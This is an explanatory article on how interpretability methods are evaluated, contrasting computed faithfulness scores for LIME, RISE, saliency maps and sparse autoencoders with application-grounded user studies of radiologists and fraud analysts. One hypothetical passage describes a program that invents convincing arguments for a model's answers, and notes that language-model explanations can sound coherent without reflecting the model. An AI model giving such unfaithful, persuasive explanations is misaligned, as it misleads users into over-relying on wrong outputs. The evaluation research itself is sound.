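# Application-grounded user studies of interpretability: what they measure and how they differ from algorithm-centred papers

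## Explanations of AI models and three ways of testing them

Interpretability research, much of which is called explainable AI (XAI), is the branch of machine learning that tries to make AI models understandable to people. It produces explanations. An explanation is what a method shows a person about why a model gave a certain output or how the model works. People want explanations because a modern model learns its behaviour from data and stores what it has learned in a mass of numbers that nobody can read. Even the chest X-ray network used in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which is tiny by current standards, had 6,963,081 of these numbers.

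Researchers test whether an explanation is good in different ways. Most write algorithm-centred papers, which propose a new explanation method, score it by computation and add a few selected examples. A much smaller number run an application-grounded user study, in which people who do a real job, such as radiologists or fraud analysts, do it with and without the explanation, and the experimenters compare the results. The term "application-grounded" comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), a position paper that sorted tests of explanations into three levels. Papers from 2026 still use its labels.

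### What an explanation looks like

The most familiar kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each piece of the input a number for its contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME with the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation is a short list of symptoms with weights, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME takes these weights from a simple linear formula, which it fits without looking inside the model. It makes many copies of the input with some pieces missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits the formula to the outputs, with the copies nearest the original counting most.

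Ribeiro and colleagues also applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME gave much of the weight to words like "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This problem could not be seen from the accuracy figure. For images, the weights are assigned to pixels or patches instead of words, and the result is a heatmap, often called a saliency map.

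Example-based explanations show the user other cases rather than parts of the present one. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, describe a model that groups data by similarity to representative cases, called exemplars, which serve as the explanation. A doctor might see an old X-ray beside the new one and learn that the model treats the two alike.

Concept-based explanations use units larger than a pixel or a word. One method measures, for example, how much a classifier's "zebra" output depends on the concept of stripes. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into many features, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. The features have no names, so someone has to look at the samples that activate a feature most strongly and summarise what they have in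 common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats that summary as the feature's explanation. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers each sorted machine-made interpretations of 40 such features into plausible and implausible. An automatic score agreed with one researcher on 38 features and with the other on 37. This is decent evidence that the score tracks what specialists find plausible, but it doesn't show whether the interpretations help anyone do anything.

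The remaining option is a model simple enough to read directly, without a separate explanation. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, give the example of a falling rule list for breast masses, a sequence of if-then rules that the reader applies from the top, with the probability of malignancy dropping at each step. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. This is hard to do for images because, as Kim and Doshi-Velez concede, opaque networks outperform everything else by a wide margin.

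A readable model can also be wrong in ways that a reader can see. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017), includes an example from a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One of the model's rules was that having asthma lowers the risk. The pattern arose because doctors regarded asthmatics with pneumonia as high-risk patients and treated them aggressively. A hospital that relaxed their treatment because of the rule would take away what had lowered their risk.

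### Why anyone needs an explanation

In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable to the extent that it can be explained to a person in a way they understand. They point out that many systems don't need to be interpretable. In some, such as postal sorting machines, mistakes do little harm. In others, such as aircraft collision avoidance, engineers have studied the problem so thoroughly that they trust the system as it is.

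They argue that explanations become necessary when a problem has an incomplete specification, meaning that the designers care about something they could not write down for the machine to optimise or for a test to check. This differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the error in an uncertain estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they cannot do the same for a consideration that was left out of the formula.

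They list several cases of this. A scientist wants knowledge, which has no formula. An engineer cannot enumerate every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender wants fair decisions, but fairness may be too abstract to encode in full, and people will not anticipate every bias. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the drug. Sometimes two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, are each clear enough, but the right trade-off between them is not. The asthma rule resembles the cholesterol case because the model predicted who would die under the usual care, while the hospital needed to know who could do without that care.

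If this is right, an explanation is valuable because it lets a person notice the gap and act on it. The explanation is a means to safety, fairness or scientific knowledge. The obvious way to test it is to see whether people get closer to those goals with it than without it, which leads almost directly to the argument for application-grounded studies.

Two things complicate this argument. First, some people do want understanding for its own sake. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) strongly criticises explanation methods without a demonstrated use, but exempts research on model internals whose main aim is scientific understanding. Second, explanations matter most where nobody can fully measure the goal, yet an experiment needs a measurable outcome. Experimenters get round this by using cases where they know the right answer and the participants do not. They then have to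 assume that an explanation that helps in those cases will also help where nobody knows the answer, which seems plausible.

The goal also depends on who is using the explanation. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, take a medical decision tool as their example. The physician has to reconcile its output with clinical expectations, and the patient needs some confidence in the recommendation. The developer wants to monitor performance and find improvements, so an explanation that serves the developer well could be useless to the patient.

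### The three levels, on one X-ray classifier

The levels of Doshi-Velez and Kim differ in who takes part and what they do:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses the people who do the real task, on that task or a part of it.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses people, often lay people, on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. It scores the explanation by some formal measure that stands in for quality, which is to say a proxy.

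In *CheXNet*, for example, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer network on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Given an image, it outputs a probability of pneumonia and a heatmap of the regions most indicative of pneumonia. The heatmap is a weighted sum of many internal maps from the network's last layers. Each map records where some visual pattern occurs, and its weight is how much that pattern counts towards "pneumonia". They tested the classifier against four radiologists on 420 images, and it beat their average (0.435 against 0.387 on F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms). They did not test the heatmap, but the paper shows several example images with captions by one of the radiologists.

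Chest X-rays can contain cues to the hospital that a pneumonia model could use instead of signs of disease, and a heatmap might reveal this. Zech and colleagues reproduced CheXNet and trained it on X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of images and the other in 1.2%. The model scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 0.815 on images from a third system. Ranking the first set of images by hospital system alone would have scored 0.861. A separate network that they trained to recognise the hospital used, among other cues, a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. The pneumonia model could have used the token too, though this does not prove that it did. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* reports that heatmaps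 for other pneumonia networks often highlighted areas with no lung tissue, which raised suspicions about the data.

So suppose someone wants to know whether CheXNet's heatmap is a good explanation.

A functionally-grounded test might remove the highlighted regions and record how much the predicted probability changes, as *CXR-Net* (2021) did for a COVID-19 classifier. Or it might compute the overlap between the heatmap and outlines of the disease that experts drew beforehand, as in *MedicalPatchNet*. Both tests can be run quickly on a computer, but their results can disagree. If the network relies on the metal token, a heatmap that highlights the token is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computes. It would do well on the removal test but badly on the overlap test. A heatmap that highlighted the lungs regardless would look convincing but hide the network's reliance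 on the token.

Examining the heatmaps more closely does not settle such disagreements. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, several methods whose chest X-ray heatmaps looked more focused to the researchers scored below a random mask on one computed measure. The researchers concluded that the measure needs caution. They may be right, but they may also have misjudged the heatmaps. Kim and Doshi-Velez recall that many saliency methods gave similar maps for a trained network and a random one, and that the field was slow to notice partly because the maps showed what people expected to see.

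For a human-grounded test, the experimenter could show lay people an X-ray with its heatmap and ask whether the network labelled it "pneumonia". In this task, called forward simulation, participants predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Participants could also pick the better of two heatmaps, or say what change to the image would reverse the output. None of these tasks requires a medical degree, so the experimenter can afford many participants. The result would show whether the heatmap conveys something about the model to people, but not whether it improves diagnosis.

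In an application-grounded test, radiologists diagnose patients. Some see only the network's probability, and others also see the heatmap. The experimenter compares both groups' diagnoses with the confirmed ones, and would especially want to know whether the heatmap helps radiologists reject the network's output when it is wrong.

### What the application-grounded level asks for

In this kind of study, Doshi-Velez and Kim allow domain experts to perform either the exact task or a simpler or partial version of it. The second option shortens the experiment and increases the number of experts willing to take part, but it can leave out important information. In the CheXNet comparison, radiologists saw only frontal images and had no information about the patients, although Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view. A heatmap study under those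 conditions would still count as application-grounded, but its result might not hold in clinical practice.

Researchers now use the term "application-grounded" somewhat loosely. *XALIGN* (2026) places its own evaluation closest to this category because domain experts interpret model explanations on a real dataset. Under the stricter 2017 criterion, an evaluation must test whether the explanation improves results on the end task it is meant to help with, such as more errors found or less discrimination.

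For both forms, the paper names explanations written by humans as an important baseline. In the X-ray case, this could be a colleague's circle on the image and a one-line note. The baseline helps to interpret a null result for the heatmap. If radiologists don't benefit from the colleague's explanation either, the task may leave little room for explanations to help. If they benefit from the colleague's explanation but not from the heatmap, the problem is with the heatmap.

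Doshi-Velez and Kim took this standard from research on human-computer interaction and visualisation, where people expect a system to do its intended task well. Researchers in those fields judge a tool for correcting cell outlines in microscope images by how well its users correct the outlines, and a homework-hint system by students' scores on a later test.

### How cheap tests were supposed to earn trust

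Studies that use real tasks and real experts are slow and expensive, and the 2017 paper did not call for everyone to run them. It proposed connecting the three levels of testing, so that results from these studies would show when the other two levels are good enough.

This can be done with a matrix in which each row is a real task, each column is an explanation method, and each entry records how well people did on that task with that method. For example, one entry might record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. With enough entries, an algorithm could look for hidden factors that explain the pattern, as a film recommendation service infers tastes from ratings, and then predict which methods would suit an untried task.

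Doshi-Velez and Kim offered guesses about the factors. Tasks might differ in whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model, how much time the user has, what the user already knows, and which part of the problem is unspecified. Methods might differ in the units they use (such as raw pixels or "neurological disorder"), how many units a person has to hold in mind, and how the units combine. Researchers could vary one factor at a time in cheap experiments with simplified tasks. If shorter explanations were reliably associated with better decisions at the bedside, length would be a reasonable proxy for evaluating bedside tools, but not necessarily for tools used by a geneticist who has a week to study the explanation.

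However, every entry requires a study in a real application. The paper acknowledges this and suggests shared repositories of problems with domain experts attached, similar to machine learning's existing public datasets. It contains no entries itself. Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues still describe the levels as separate silos, in which researchers optimise measures such as faithfulness without checking that they correlate with usefulness in any application. They propose a more modest version of the same idea, in which researchers treat each computed score as a hypothesis about one particular task and test it with people on that task before relying on it.

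Doshi-Velez and Kim thought computed scores alone were most appropriate where earlier experiments with people had already validated the class of model or the measure. For example, a researcher who makes a validated kind of rule list more accurate need not show again that people can read it. They also accepted computed scores for methods that are not yet mature, and where experiments on people would be unethical. Their general rule was that the evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who claim their method helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least run a human experiment on a closely related task, while those who claim to optimise a formal measure better can report that measure.

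This standard is fairly lenient, and most algorithm-centred papers could meet it in some way. But the first permission applies only if someone has actually done the validation, and the permission for immature methods has no time limit.

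## What algorithm-centred papers measure and what user studies measure

A computed score depends on the model, the explanation and some data. Readers affect it only through the assumptions researchers made about them when designing the score. The result of a user study also depends on what people do with the explanation. This difference causes most of the disagreements between the two kinds of test.

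### Scores for feature attributions

LIME, the method behind the flu example, has a faithfulness score built in, because it finds its weights by making that score as good as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues call the model $f$, the input $x$ and the simple linear formula $g$. Each altered copy of the input comes in two versions: $z$, which the model can read, and $z'$, a string of ones and zeros that records which words or image patches are still present. The score is a weighted sum of squared gaps between the model and the formula:

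$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. Suppose the model outputs 0.9 on some copy and the formula outputs 0.7. This gap adds 0.04 to the total if the copy is almost identical to the original, but only about 0.0007 if the copy is at a distance of $2\sigma$.

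A low total establishes local fidelity, meaning that the formula closely approximates the model on slightly damaged versions of this one input. LIME's users have to choose how wide "local" should be, and Moshkovitz and colleagues object that they must do so without knowing what aspect of the explanation this choice controls. A formula of this kind also cannot approximate every model. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", whose behaviour a list of image patches cannot express.

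"Why Should I Trust You?" also tests more directly whether LIME identifies the features a model uses. It trains models that use at most 10 features for any input, so the important features are known, and counts how many of them LIME recovers. LIME recovered more than 90% on average. The result is clear, but the test only works on models that people could have read without LIME, so one has to assume that LIME does as well on the opaque models it is meant for.

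LIME minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In the version for text and images, the penalty is infinite if more than $K$ weights are non-zero and zero otherwise. The number of non-zero weights, written $\lVert w_g\rVert_0$, is the usual measure of sparsity. Sparsity matters only because readers can supposedly take in a short list but not a long one. Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to 10 in their computed experiments and 6 in an experiment with lay people choosing between classifiers. They suggested that $K$ could be as large as the user can handle, but left other values to future work. A sparsity score therefore measures how short an explanation is, but the researcher has to assume that it is short enough and that the reader did not need the omitted features.

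Other fidelity measures test the weights directly, without using the formula. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists four: region perturbation, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimation and infidelity. All four change parts of the input and compare the model's response with what the explanation implied. The best-known tests of this kind for images are the deletion and insertion curves, which *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed along with a heatmap method of the same name.

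For the deletion curve, the researcher removes the most important pixels first, according to the heatmap, and records the model's probability for the original class after each step. If $h_0$ is the probability for the intact image and $h_n$ the probability when nothing is left, the deletion score is the area under the curve:

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

A small area is good, because it means the probability dropped sharply as soon as the supposedly important pixels were removed. For insertion, the researcher starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, and a large area is good. With a standard image classifier, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a method that builds its heatmap from the network's last layers. On insertion, RISE scored 0.727, LIME 0.694 and Grad-CAM 0.677. RISE finds its weights by dimming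 random parts of the image and watching the output, so the test resembles the method itself. But LIME also greys out patches, and it scored worse than RISE on both tests.

A half-deleted photograph resembles nothing in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may label an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon, so they blur the starting image for insertion. They don't blur for deletion, because a good classifier can guess the missing details from the blur. Every method got a higher insertion score with a blurred start. The choice can also affect how methods rank. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion, which begins near the real image, to insertion from a black canvas, which favours heatmaps that are spread out. The paper uses this to explain why RISE does best on insertion while its own method does best on deletion. A good score on either metric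 shows that the highlighted pixels matter to the output under one way of removing pixels, but not whether a reader could tell from the heatmap what about those pixels mattered.

Stability, or robustness, is the property that similar inputs get similar explanations. If $E(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$, one common way to compute it is to look for the worst case among nearby inputs:

$$S(x)=\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

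Lower values mean more stable explanations. A method that gives the same explanation for every input scores zero, so a low value is useful only if the explanations are also faithful. Stability and faithfulness can conflict. If the model treats two nearly identical loan applicants very differently, a faithful explanation has to change sharply between them. Stability matters only if the reader compares explanations across cases and would be confused by the changes. An auditor might do that, but someone who sees each case once would not notice them.

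### The randomisation checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that many saliency maps looked alike for trained and random networks. They proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the heatmap each time. In the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Both tests measured how similar the heatmaps were, for example by the rank correlation of their pixels. High similarity is a failure, because an explanation that stays the same when what the network learned is removed or changed cannot be describing what it learned.

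Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed the randomisation test, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was randomised. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

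Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. A bird was still visible in their heatmaps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized many layers. The rank correlation also stayed high when they ignored the sign of each pixel's weight, but it fell to zero almost at once when they kept the sign. The maps therefore did depend on the model, but someone looking at them could easily miss this.

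The results of these tests depend on the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the check on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. The paper finds that such checks give no reason to prefer plain backpropagation to Guided Backpropagation. I would still take a clear failure on the task at hand as a good reason not to use a method to find faults in a model. A pass is much weaker evidence because it rules out only one defect.

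Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly criticise faithfulness tests in general, because randomising the model, removing parts of the input and retraining without those parts each capture a different idea of faithfulness. A method can therefore pass some of these tests and fail others.

### Scores for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns a model's internal activity $x$ into a long list of feature values $h$, and then tries to rebuild the activity from that list. Calling the rebuilt version $\hat{x}$, researchers train the autoencoder to minimise

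$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Papers then report the average number of active features per input, written L0, and some rescaled version of the error. One is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Another is loss recovered, for which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the formula

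$$1-\frac{CE(\hat{x})-CE(x)}{CE(0)-CE(x)}$$

$CE$ is the language model's error at predicting the next piece of text when it runs on the reconstruction, on the original activity, or on zeros. If those errors were 3.1, 3.0 and 8.0 respectively, the loss recovered would be 98%. The figure looks impressive partly because it is measured against wiping out a layer's activity, a baseline that is very easy to beat.

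These numbers show that the features together preserve most of the information in the activity, but not that any single feature is meaningful. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible state its own feature, but people would learn nothing from those features.

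Something similar happens in less extreme cases. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

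Researchers therefore also score the features' labels. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description. A judge, usually also a language model, then uses the description to predict which of $M$ new texts will activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the score as the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{label score}=\frac{\text{number of texts that the judge predicted correctly}}{M}$$

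This resembles forward simulation, except that a language model makes the predictions instead of a person, and it predicts the behaviour of a single feature instead of a whole model. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) traces the approach to earlier work on individual neurons.

In one variant, simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token (a word or part of a word), and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026). In another, fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. Different variants can give the same label very different scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature whose label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 when the judge had to pick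 out whole texts that activate the feature, and another whose label scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation.

A high score also needs a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, the label scores were similar to those for trained models. Korznikov and colleagues instead froze parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and got a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

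*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found another problem with fuzzing. In 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, a rule that never reads the label reached 0.979 balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. A judge could therefore do well on these runs with a useless label. The label's content clearly did matter in simulation on ordinary stretches of text, where the average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

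Even a sound label score rests on the assumptions that a person would use the label as the judge does, and that predicting when a feature is active helps with something the person wants to do. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) took a step towards checking the second assumption. It ran eight measures, including tasks such as removing a model's knowledge of a subject, on more than 200 autoencoders and found that gains on the usual measures did not reliably carry over to practical performance. But no people took part in those tasks either.

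### The arms of a user study

A user study compares people working under different conditions, called arms. Two experiments on fraud detection show how to set them up. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave professional analysts more information in three stages, and Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, added placebo explanations. Together this makes four kinds of arm:

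- **Data only:** the analyst sees the transaction, including addresses, items and card history.
- **Data and model output:** the analyst also sees the model's fraud score.
- **Data, model output and explanation:** the analyst also sees which features raised or lowered the score.
- **Data, model output and placebo:** the explanation has the same format, but its content is random or irrelevant.

If $P$ is performance on the task, the incremental effect of the explanation is

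$$\Delta_{\text{explanation}}=P(\text{data}+\text{output}+\text{explanation})-P(\text{data}+\text{output})$$

The difference between the explanation arm and the data-only arm measures the value of the whole system. It is the sum of $\Delta_{\text{explanation}}$ and the effect of the model's output, and the output may account for all of it. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study for relying on this comparison. In that study, five anaesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, and they did better with a system that showed predictions and explanations than without it. Since no arm had predictions alone, the study provides no evidence about the explanations.

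The placebo arm controls for the possibility that any explanation on the screen, whatever it contains, might prompt people to slow down and think. Subtracting performance with the placebo from performance with the real explanation isolates the effect of the content. Amarasinghe and colleagues used one placebo that listed random features from the model's full set and another that listed features with no plausible bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address.

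Presentation can cause the same kind of confusion when a study compares several explanation methods. Jesus and colleagues showed six features for every method, worded them the same way, and used green for features that lowered the risk score and red for those that raised it. Otherwise, analysts might have preferred a method for its layout.

Ideally, the experimenters would assign people to arms at random. Both fraud experiments had only three analysts, so every analyst worked in every arm and the experimenters randomised the transactions instead. But people change during a study, so if the explanation arms come last, practice or boredom can look like an effect of the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by the final arms, which were the placebos.

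### What to record

Accuracy is the obvious outcome to measure when the experimenters know the right answers. Jesus and colleagues also recorded recall, the share of frauds that the analysts caught, and the false positive rate, the share of legitimate transactions that they blocked. They preferred these to precision, the share of blocked transactions that were fraudulent, because experimenters can calculate the necessary sample size in advance only for recall and the false positive rate. They know beforehand how many frauds and legitimate transactions are in the sample, but not how many transactions the analysts will block.

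Time matters wherever people have a queue of cases to get through. An explanation takes time to read but might save more by directing attention to the right part of the case, so researchers have to time people to find out whether it makes them faster overall.

Accuracy treats all errors as equal, which they rarely are. A cost-weighted loss corrects this:

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\,\bigl(c_{\text{miss}}\,m_i+c_{\text{alarm}}\,a_i\bigr)$$

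Here $v_i$ is the value at stake in case $i$, $m_i$ is 1 if the person missed a real problem and 0 otherwise, $a_i$ is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and each $c$ is the cost of one type of error. Amarasinghe and colleagues used a version of this for fraud, called percent dollar regret. The people who run the operation have to supply the costs, and the result can depend heavily on those costs.

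Two further measures separate the cases by whether the model was right:

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong outputs that people followed}}{\text{all wrong outputs}},\qquad \text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{right outputs that people rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

Over-reliance and under-reliance matter because people often hope explanations will lead users to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation that does this lowers both, while one that only makes the model more persuasive lowers under-reliance but raises over-reliance.

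Agreement between users matters if a customer's fate should not depend on which analyst picked up the case. To measure it, experimenters give several people the same cases. The raw share of matching decisions is misleading when one answer is much more common, so Jesus and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar{P}-\bar{P}_e}{1-\bar{P}_e}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the observed agreement between pairs of users and $\bar{P}_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In one of their arms, analysts agreed 63% of the time, which sounds respectable, but kappa was −0.02. The analysts were calling about 77% of transactions legitimate, and two people who did that at random would agree about 65% of the time. High agreement is not necessarily good, of course, since an explanation could lead everyone to the same mistake.

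Finally, experimenters can ask people what they think. Jesus and colleagues had analysts rate statements on a five-point scale, including one that the explanation had helped them decide faster. They asked only in the explanation arms, so the ratings have no baseline. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked about confidence and the quality of the information in every arm. They also let analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague, so the escalation rate gave a behavioural measure of confidence. Self-reported trust helps show whether people would adopt a tool, but it is a poor measure of whether the tool helps, because trusting a wrong output does harm.

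### An invented example with 100 cases

In a hypothetical study, people make a yes-or-no decision on each of 100 cases with the help of a model that is right on 80 of them. In one arm they see only the model's output, and in the other they also see an explanation that is perfectly faithful to the model.

| | Output alone | Output and faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People right, of the 80 cases where the model is right | 76 | 79 |
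| People right, of the 20 cases where the model is wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance | 80% (16 of 20) | 95% (19 of 20) |
| Under-reliance | 5% (4 of 80) | about 1% (1 of 80) |

The explanation did not change people's accuracy, but it led them to follow the model on 98 cases instead of 92. The six extra cases gained them three correct answers where the model was right and lost them three where it was wrong.

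Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If following a wrong output counts as a loss of 5 and rejecting a right one as a loss of 1, the total loss rises from 84 to 96. If the two losses are swapped, the total falls from 36 to 24.

No faithfulness score could show any of this, because the score depends only on the model and the explanation. Both would be the same if the readers were more sceptical and caught 10 of the model's 20 errors instead of 1. Careful readers can also miss errors. Suppose a fraud model flags a purchase because the delivery address is new and the order is unusually large, but the customer is buying a wedding present. The explanation is true and the reasons are sensible, so the analyst has more grounds to accept a wrong output. A faithful explanation exposes an error most easily when the reason is visibly bad, as with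 the metal token in the corner of an X-ray.

A faithful explanation can also be unhelpful for more mundane reasons. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention a heatmap that correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist has already found, and a correct explanation that an applicant would have received a different decision at another age.

### The best case for computed measures

Petsiuk and colleagues argued for keeping people out of the evaluation altogether, because people judge an explanation by what they themselves would have looked at, and a model may have looked at something else. The metal token was a problem for the overlap test for the same reason. Their argument is strong against asking people whether an explanation seems right, but weaker against application-grounded studies, in which the experimenters judge people's decisions rather than their approval of the explanation.

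But those studies have a similar weakness. In another invented case with the same model, people who see only the output are right on 70 of the 80 cases where the model is right and on 5 of the other 20, an accuracy of 75%. A program that ignores how the model works then writes a convincing argument for whatever answer the model gave. If people now accept every output, their accuracy rises to 80%. A user study that recorded only accuracy would show a five-point gain from the explanations, even though their claims about the model were all made up.

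A placebo arm might not catch this, because random features are not persuasive and would probably produce no such gain. The rise in over-reliance from 75% to 100% would be a warning sign. The randomisation check would expose the program directly, because its argument for a given answer would stay the same after the researchers scrambled the network. This is a realistic worry for language models, because their explanations can sound coherent without reflecting what the model does, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note.

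Where the user only needs to know whether to rely on an output, Moshkovitz and colleagues accept something like the view that an explanation's truth hardly matters if people make better decisions. But the gain in the invented case comes entirely from the model's accuracy. If the model were right on only 60 of the next 100 cases, people who accepted every output would fall to 60% too. A developer who wants to repair the model, or an auditor looking for discrimination, also needs the explanation to be true, because they will act on its description of the model after the individual case is closed.

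A faithfulness test shows whether an explanation describes the model, and a user study shows whether it helps particular people with a particular task. An explanation can succeed at either and fail at the other. Computed scores also scale better. Karvonen and colleagues required every evaluation to finish within one to two hours per autoencoder, which let them compare more than 200 autoencoders. Nobody could recruit enough radiologists or fraud analysts for that many comparisons, and asking them to test a heatmap that a randomisation check could have ruled out in an afternoon would waste their time.

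## Simplified tasks and simulated users as substitutes

Because application-grounded studies are expensive, researchers have looked for cheaper tests that would lead to the same conclusions. They can give people a simpler task, ask people what they think of the explanation, or replace the people with a program. The main experiments that check whether these substitutes work used students or lay people, mostly from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Some of these participants made decisions with an AI's help, which is closer to an end task than predicting the AI's output, but still quite different from the decisions professionals make at work.

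### The same explanations on two tasks

The most direct comparison comes from Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They invented an AI that judged from a photograph whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food, and scripted its answers to be right on 18 of 24 plates. One type of explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. An attentive person could sometimes use these explanations to spot an error. In one case, the similar plates revealed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

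In the proxy task, 183 people saw each plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Everyone who got explanations saw one type for half the plates and the other type for the rest.

| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
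|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: people who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the tasks. The proxy task also did not reveal the 15-point difference in how well people handled the AI's errors. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had given the same answer as the AI. This over-reliance was 37% with the photographs and 52% with the ingredients. Oddly, a researcher choosing by people's preference would have picked the better explanation in the proxy task but the worse one in the decision task.

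The decision task also had the arms needed to isolate the effect of the explanations. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with recommendations and explanations, so the explanations added six percentage points. But anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, so the gain may have come partly from people following the AI more often.

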